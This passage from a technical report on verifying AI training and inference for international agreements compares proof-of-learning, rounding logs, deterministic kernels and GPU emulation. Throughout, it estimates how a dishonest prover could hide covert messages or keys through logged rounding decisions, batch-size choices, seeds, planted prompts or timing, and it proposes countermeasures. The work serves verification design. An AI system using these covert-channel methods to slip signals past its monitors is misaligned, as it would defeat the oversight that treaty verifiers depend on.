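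The limit is much less strict for hidden messages. Suppose a gradient has a million entries and the prover shifts each by a billionth of C. The combined deviation is a millionth of C, so 10,000 steps would use only 0.01 units, even though each step involves a million small choices. Many of these changes might disappear when the system rounds the updated weights, but the limit on total distance wouldn't prevent the rest from carrying a message.

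### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the tolerance altogether. Their trainer and auditor, who correspond to the prover and verifier, can use different types of GPU and still get identical weights:

1. The trainer calculates in FP64, although the client wants a model in FP32.
2. After each layer, in both the forward and backward pass, it rounds the results to FP32. This usually erases the differences between GPUs, because they are confined to the extra digits.
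3. Where a result is close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers, it records whether it rounded up or down.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation in FP64 and copies the recorded decision wherever its own rounding went the other way.
5. Both sides save hashes of their weights at intervals and compare them. If they disagree, a search through the hashes finds the first interval where the runs differ.

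The third step is necessary because two nearly equal results can round differently. With rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. But the auditor should not copy the trainer's rounding direction every time. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001, both should round to 3. The trainer rounded up, and an auditor who also rounded up would get 4. The trainer therefore records "ignore" for results far from a midpoint.

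The method produced identical weights for every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. The costs were as follows:

| | ResNet-50 (image classifier) | GPT-2 (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Full training | Fine-tuning |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
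| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Decisions the auditor had to correct per step | about 25 | about 21 |

At these rates, the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would need a log of 7.5 terabytes. The GPT-2 run, with only about 2,100 steps, would need about 43 gigabytes. The times probably understate the overhead, since Srivastava and colleagues list the slower high-precision arithmetic as a separate limitation.

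### Could the log carry a message?

The trainer writes the log, so a dishonest trainer can choose what to record wherever the auditor would accept either decision. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could find n such places and pick one of the 2^n models that the different choices lead to. They argue that the risk is small because each of these models results from the correct data and settings, so the trainer can't plant a backdoor of its choice.

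That argument doesn't rule out a covert signal, because a signal doesn't require the model to behave in any particular way. A choice among 2^n models can convey n bits. If n equaled the number of corrections in the experiments, the signal could carry about two million bits (roughly 240 kilobytes) for the ResNet-50 run and 45,000 bits for GPT-2. Either amount is far too small to smuggle out a large model but more than enough for encryption keys.

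The published method leaves much more room for covert signals, because the auditor's algorithm copies a recorded rounding decision without checking that its own result was close to a midpoint. A trainer could therefore write "up" or "down" for almost any result, use the same rounding in its own run, and get matching hashes. The GPT-2 log has about 92 million entries per step, so in principle each step offers up to 92 million binary choices. But the finished weights can hold only about 3.7 billion bits in total, and an accomplice would have to see them to read the message.

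An auditor could close most of this gap by copying decisions only for results near a midpoint. Under Srivastava and colleagues' thresholds for each type of layer, and assuming results are spread evenly between FP32 numbers, about 7% of results in linear layers and 39% in the image model's convolutional layers would still qualify. The auditor should also count its corrections. An honest GPT-2 run needs about 21 per step, so a trainer that caused thousands would stand out.

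### Fixing the order of addition

Two parties that add numbers in the same order don't need a log. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that fixes this order for the main operations of a language model. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps always adds the terms of each entry from first to last, but different processors can calculate different entries at the same time.

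Verde uses this library to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to at least two companies, and if their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their saved weights to find the first training step where they disagree. The companies re-run that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee then recomputes at most one operation. Because the match must be exact, a cheater has no tolerance to exploit. The method fails if all the companies give the same false result, but a treaty verifier could avoid this by doing one of the runs itself.

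Fixing the order of floating-point operations slows training. On an A100, RepOps added 67% to the training time of a Llama model with about one billion weights, and 312% to that of the much smaller DistilBERT. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight Llama took 126% longer. All these tests used FP32 on a single GPU, and Arun and colleagues leave training on several GPUs to future work.

Other results suggest that fixed-order training doesn't have to be this slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for deterministic training of a seven-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s, although their method makes runs repeatable only on the same type of hardware, while RepOps works across different types. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's April 2026 report on its V4 models also describes deterministic kernels, and frontier developers already prefer such kernels in training because they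 make runs more stable and easier to reproduce. So a prover might adopt them for its own reasons, though an outside verifier would still need the prover's software, settings and data to repeat the run.

### Checking without a full replay

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a successor to proof-of-learning. After every step, their system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result, instead of saving the full weights. It also replays about 1% of steps. In tests on models with 100 million to two billion weights, it reliably detected meaningful amounts of undeclared data. Training the two-billion-weight model, split between two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as usual.

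The replays run on the trainer's own hardware, which avoids differences between GPU types. But the practical version relies on disguised software that the trainer supposedly can't alter, which is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model's behaviour without changing the compressed weights, and the system detected every attempt they report. Their test allowed relative differences of about 10^−5, or roughly 100 ULP in FP32. They didn't test for hidden messages, which could use much smaller changes than an attack on the model's behaviour.

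Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking training with zero-knowledge proofs, which would convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. Existing systems convert the model's numbers to a simpler format, so they don't prove what the GPU calculated. The new design would check the original BF16 and FP32 arithmetic. The trainer would commit to its data, its starting weights and hashes of intermediate results, and would later have to prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct. Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months to build and to slow training by roughly 2–10%, but the first version wouldn't cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

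Random checks could still miss a short message. If a prover altered 100 of a tensor's ten million entries and the verifier checked 1,000 entries at random, the verifier would have only about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. A message that needed many alterations would be easier to catch.

### Evidence from training and from inference

Some findings from inference should carry over, because training uses the same tensor cores. Badash and colleagues reproduced GPU matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, and these make up most of the work in both passes. Nobody has yet used their method to replay a whole training run, which would also require matching the all-reduce and every other operation. The table separates the methods that people have tested on training from those that remain partly or wholly untested:

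| Method | Status | Tested on | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Built, later broken | Training of image classifiers | Weights within a set distance |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Built | Training and fine-tuning on three GPU types | Identical weights, given the rounding log |
| Arun and colleagues | Built | Training and fine-tuning in FP32 on one GPU | Identical results |
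| Ge and colleagues | Built | Differentially private training | Small deviations up to a total |
| Liu and Sharma | Built | Training of models with up to two billion weights | Matching hashes and a sample of replayed steps |
| Badash and colleagues | Built | Matrix multiplication only | Identical results |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Proposed | Only parts, such as the cost of determinism | Correct results at randomly chosen points |

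Estimates of covert capacity for inference don't apply to training. Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.086 bits per token assumes the accomplice sees only text, but an accomplice who obtains a trained model can read every weight. For training, Ge and colleagues limit how far a prover can move the weights, and Srivastava and colleagues count the models the prover could choose between. Neither measures how many hidden bits would survive to the end of a run.

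## Exact reproducibility: what it closes and what it costs

A bit-exact check accepts only one result for each declared computation, so the covert capacity of the numbers is log₂ 1, or zero bits. One mismatch is enough to start an investigation, whereas a check with a tolerance needs long-run statistics. Sampling also becomes fully effective again, because the verifier recognises every false record it draws.

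A prover can make inference reproducible in two ways. It can run software whose results don't depend on the batch, which usually makes inference somewhat slower. Or it can keep its ordinary software and record the conditions of each run, which the verifier must then reproduce.

### Fixing the order of every sum

To make its kernels batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three operations, because only these contain long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

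Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires adding up their squares. The invariant kernel gives each token to one processor, which does the whole sum. When there are fewer tokens than processors, an ordinary kernel would split each sum to use the idle processors, but this would change the order of addition, so the simplest invariant kernel leaves them idle.

For matrix multiplication, the Lab used one kernel configuration for all shapes, with a fixed tile size and tensor-core instruction and no split-K. This reduces performance most for small batches. If the instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has only 32, most of the chip's work is on padding.

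Attention is harder because it sums over the earlier tokens, which the software may have processed in several pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are already in memory when 48 more arrive. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If all 128 tokens had arrived together, it would have needed only four. To get the same blocks in both cases, the software has to store the new tokens alongside the old ones before the sum begins.

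For long texts, the kernel must also split the attention sum, or decoding becomes very slow. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, so it might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. An invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, for instance at 256 tokens, so it always splits the same text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kernels that avoid splitting the attention sum in this way. One computes attention for a whole text on a single processor. The other spreads a text over several processors when too few texts remain to keep the chip busy, but adds in the same order. The kernels differ in speed, but their outputs agree in every bit, so a verifier couldn't tell from them which one ran. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and gave up split-K in most cases.

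### Fixing the choice of kernel or the shape of the batch

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the batch affects the result only by influencing which kernel the software chooses. Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues on this observation, finds the few values through which the batch influences this choice and fixes them before the server starts. It had to fix six values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

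A server can also fix the shape of the batch without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt by itself and pads every decode batch to the same size with dummy entries. Most ordinary kernels treat all positions in a batch of a given shape alike, so a request gets the same bits whatever else is in the batch. Attention and the sums across GPUs still need special settings. Qi and colleagues also fix the batch dimensions.

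In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the server generates tokens with ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups before releasing them. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests in the paper's tests needed no correction. The operator can limit this method to requests that need reproducible answers, but that advantage largely disappears in verification, because the prover mustn't know which answers the verifier will check.

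### What batch invariance costs

In Thinking Machines Lab's article, the 20% performance loss that Cankaya cites for the Lab's kernels applies only to matrix multiplication, compared with cuBLAS. A complete server using these kernels to run Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short answers, while standard vLLM took 26 seconds. A prover that secretly switched to the standard server would therefore free 38% of its time rather than 20%.

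Even for matrix multiplication, the loss in speed can exceed 20%. Gond and colleagues tested the Lab's kernel on matrices with the dimensions of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the 527 trillion for cuBLAS.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now include their own deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode with its two faster attention kernels. Later measurements, on other models and under heavier loads, are mostly worse. The table gives the time taken relative to the same program or kernels with standard settings:

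| Measured by | What they tested | Model and set-up | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, with three attention kernels | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1.24–1.55 |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, batches of four | More than 2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixed batch shape | Same | 1.05–1.07 |
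| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-235B, one decode step for 32 requests | 4.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed batch shape (CoRun) | Same | 1.7 |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.67–10.3 |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | Same | 1.04–1.17 |

The highest ratios come from servers whose queues kept growing, so they include a lot of waiting time. When Xin and colleagues gave each server a load it could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they describe.

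*DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of its kernels "minimal" but gives no percentage when describing them. The claim is plausible, since Detent shows that a server can be batch-invariant and almost as fast as usual. Most of the overhead in the other rows seems to come from slow kernels, not from the fixed order itself.

Detent's low overhead depends on tuning the fixed values to the expected traffic. On long documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long with values tuned for chat as with values tuned for those documents. An agreement that froze the values for years could therefore make the model much slower to run as usage changed.

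### Where deterministic modes still disagree

A deterministic mode may be reliable for one model and not for another. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on an H200. They varied the batch, how the software split the prompt, whether it reused stored results, and whether a token went through prefill or decode. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode gave identical logits in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. On Gemma3-4B, both programs produced mismatches in every kind of test. With one attention kernel, vLLM's mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches.

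Agreement between prefill and decode is especially valuable because it lets a verifier check a finished answer exactly in one prefill pass instead of replaying it token by token. Prefill and decode matched in the vLLM mode on Llama-3.1-8B, and also in SGLang's mode with one attention kernel. With another kernel, SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Detent's prefill and decode matched on three models, tested with 512 sampled answers per model.

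Qin and colleagues also wrote a serving program, Vosti, and proved that its scheduling and caching of earlier results can't change a request's logits. An automated checker proved the corresponding property for its kernels. These proofs assume that the compiler works correctly. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and it decoded 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though more slowly than SGLang's. Such proofs would suit an agreement between states better than tests do, because the party being verified could look for an untested case in which results still vary.

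### Recording the conditions

Cankaya's approach leaves the prover's software unchanged. To reproduce a result, the verifier needs five items in addition to the input and the sampling settings:

1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
3. how the prover divides the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
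5. the batch size in every forward pass

This adds almost nothing to the cost of serving, but it requires a very accurate log. If the log gave the wrong batch size for one pass in 100,000, and each error changed the bits, about 0.6% of 600-token answers would fail an exact replay. A sample of 3,200 answers would then contain about 19 false alarms. A tolerance would prevent most of them. Batch-invariant software also avoids them, because the verifier doesn't need the batch size.

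Nobody could store all of a model's activations for comparison, so Cankaya suggests storing a hash of the last layer's output for the last token of a long text. This output depends on all the earlier tokens through attention, so a deviation almost anywhere in the computation would probably change the hash. The method works only with exact replay, since hashes can't be used to tell whether two results were close. Like other fingerprints of activations, the hash doesn't authenticate the text, so the verifier still has to check the tokens against the seed.

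### Emulating a GPU on ordinary processors

Cankaya wrote an emulator for verifiers who can't use the prover's type of GPU. It runs on a CPU and reproduces the GPU's results bit for bit for Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

The emulator imitates how the tensor cores drop low-order bits. For an A100, this means keeping a window 26 bits wide. The size of the running total affects which bits they drop, so the emulator has to add the groups of products in the same order as the GPU.

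Cankaya ran the GPU's own circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots on every possible input and saved the outputs. The table for one exponential function covers all 32-bit inputs and takes up 4 GB. A verifier with these tables no longer needs the GPU.

Software also complicates exact reproduction. NVIDIA's compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition, which rounds the result once instead of twice. PyTorch has changed the order of addition in normalisation between versions. Cankaya couldn't reduce cuBLAS's choice of kernels to a simple rule, but cuBLAS has a programming interface that returns the kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya collected these results in a catalogue and assigned each kernel to one of four orders of addition. The entries for hundreds of thousands of shapes take up only a few megabytes.

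The emulator exactly reproduced all of the roughly 71 million numbers in the attention part of one layer for a 4,000-token text on an A100. It also reproduced the other main part of a layer, the feed-forward block, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it reproduced a complete pass through all 36 layers for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The exception was the H100 with a text of 100 tokens. In one matrix multiplication, 37.9% of the numbers differed, because cuBLAS had switched to a proprietary kernel that the emulator couldn't imitate. Cankaya calls this an edge case, since the mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens. But the choice of kernel depends on the number of rows, and a decode batch of 100 requests has as many rows as a prompt of 100 tokens. The published tests processed whole texts at once, as in prefill, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in decode.

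### Reconstructing closed kernels

Later work suggests that proprietary kernels are a temporary obstacle. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out, without seeing its code, how cuBLAS groups the terms of a sum. They set every term to zero except 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number. If the large pair comes after the tiny number in the same group, the tiny number is lost to rounding when the first large number is added, and the result is zero. If the pair falls in a later group, it cancels separately and the result is the tiny number. By moving the pair along a sum of 576 terms, they found that cuBLAS had divided the sum into three groups of 192.

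They then wrote open kernels that add in the same order. On a GB300, a newer NVIDIA chip, these matched cuBLAS exactly on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. In those 60 cases, cuBLAS wrongly left out the last terms of very long sums, a bug that an exact verifier would have to copy.

The method also worked on the H100, so it should cover the kernel that Cankaya couldn't emulate. However, Yang and colleagues tested individual multiplications, not whole models. The method needs a separate table for each type of GPU and each generation of cuBLAS.

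The emulator also covers only NVIDIA chips and only inference, and training adds further sums. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, so extending it to them looks feasible. No emulator can predict the result of atomic additions.

### The verifier's computing bill

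Random sampling keeps the cost of emulation manageable. Processing a text takes roughly

2 × active weights × tokens

operations, where the active weights are those that the model uses for each token. Cankaya assumes a model with 100 billion active weights and a 192-core server CPU with a peak of 27 trillion operations per second, and works out how many CPUs could finish a day's checks in a day:

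| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked per day | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per request | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per day | 3.8 × 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^20 |
| Operations per second | 44 trillion | 7,400 trillion |
| CPUs, before the cost of emulation | 3 | 275 |

The two results aren't quite comparable, because the lower one assumes that the CPUs reach 60% of their peak speed, while the higher one, 275, assumes full speed. At 60%, the higher estimate would be about 460.

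Emulation is also much slower than ordinary arithmetic, because the CPU has to imitate every rounding step. Cankaya expects this to multiply the number of CPUs needed by at least ten, to about 30 to 4,600. The factor of ten is a guessed minimum, not a measurement. The formula also leaves out the part of the attention work that grows with the length of the text. For a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers (an assumed size), this part equals the feed-forward work at about 24,000 tokens, so the higher estimate is probably too low unless the model uses a form of attention that needs less computation.

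Even so, the lower estimate is tiny compared with the work it checks. It is about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computation that Cankaya estimates for OpenRouter's traffic of two trillion tokens. A treaty inspector could provide that much computation, and even thousands of CPUs would cost little compared with a large AI data centre.

### Keeping the software reproducible

Critics of exact replay object that it requires the whole software stack to be reproducible at once. The match breaks if a single component varies, whether a maths library, a compiler, a custom kernel or the communication between chips. An update to any of them can change the output bits without warning. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep revalidating it, and might move serious work to unmonitored hardware.

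For inference, the evidence weakens this objection considerably. In Cankaya's tests, unmodified software gave repeatable results unless it used atomic additions. Updates don't invalidate old records either, because the verifier can keep the old software version to replay them. The prover therefore needs to archive old versions more than it needs to freeze its software stack. It could also replay some of its own requests after each update, before putting the new version into service.

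But the archive has to be complete. Yang and colleagues note that a graphics driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the program starts, so a new driver can change the results of an unchanged program. Cankaya's list of software versions doesn't name the driver, and an agreement should probably include it.

The objection is stronger for verifiers who use an emulator, because someone has to update the emulator whenever a library or chip changes the arithmetic. Batch-invariant software also needs upkeep. Gond and colleagues note that it requires a second set of kernels that exists only for reproducibility, and the mismatches on Gemma3-4B show that support for one model may not carry over to the next. Detent automates some of this work. It analyses each new version of the serving program once, and tuning for a type of traffic took 10 to 20 minutes in the main tests.

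For training, the objection still has force, because the verifier has to reproduce far more of the system.

### Choices that survive an exact replay

An exact replay doesn't stop a prover with ordinary kernels from signalling through its choice of batch size or other conditions. Cankaya doesn't calculate how much a prover could hide in this choice. A simple count gives an upper limit. If the rules allow k settings for a forward pass, one request can have at most k different results in that pass, so the choice can carry at most

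log₂ k bits.

With 64 permitted batch sizes, that is six bits per pass, or 3,000 bits for an answer that takes 500 passes.

The choice carries information only if the accomplice can see its effect. Batch sizes that give the same bits therefore count as one setting. If the accomplice sees only text, batch sizes that lead to the same token also count as one. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, changing the batch size changed 0.3–1.3% of tokens. If 1% of positions offered a choice between two tokens, a 500-token answer could carry about five bits of information, or 0.01 bits per token.

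That is half of the 0.02 bits per token that follow from Rinberg and colleagues' rough values for a tolerance. Exact replay with freely chosen batch sizes may therefore leave almost as much room for hidden signals in the text as a tight tolerance does. The true figure could be higher, because a prover with 64 sizes to try would find more positions where at least one size changes the token. To exploit those positions, though, the prover has to work out the effect of each size in advance, and all the requests in a batch share the same size.

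How often the prover may choose matters more than the number of settings. Detent permits 1,607,040 combinations of settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the tested hardware. If the prover picks one combination before the server starts and keeps it, the choice carries at most 20.6 bits in total, and less if some combinations give identical results. If the prover could pick a new combination for every pass, the limit for 500 passes would be about 10,300 bits, more than the 8,600 bits the answer itself can hold.

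A fixed rule removes this freedom. CoRun, for example, runs every prompt alone and gives every decode batch the same shape. Batch-invariant kernels also remove it, but they erase the trace that undeclared requests might leave in the bits. If the batch size has to vary, the prover could commit to the list of waiting requests, and a random number from the verifier could then determine how to group them. The verifier should also control the sampling seed, because the prover could otherwise use it to carry a message. Restarts need a rule too, because a prover who may blame a fault and rerun a request under other conditions has another choice that could carry a message.

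Exact replay also takes the input as given. If a dishonest prover can write a stolen key into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it, the answer will contain the key and still match the replay in every bit. To prevent this, the verifier needs evidence that each prompt came from outside, and it has to be equally suspicious of documents the model retrieves from internal storage.

Timing can carry a message without changing any output. If an accomplice can distinguish four delays, each answer conveys two bits, and a million answers a day convey two million bits. The network device described earlier, which overwrites the timing of packets, would remove such signals only if its schedule were coarse enough to hide the delays.
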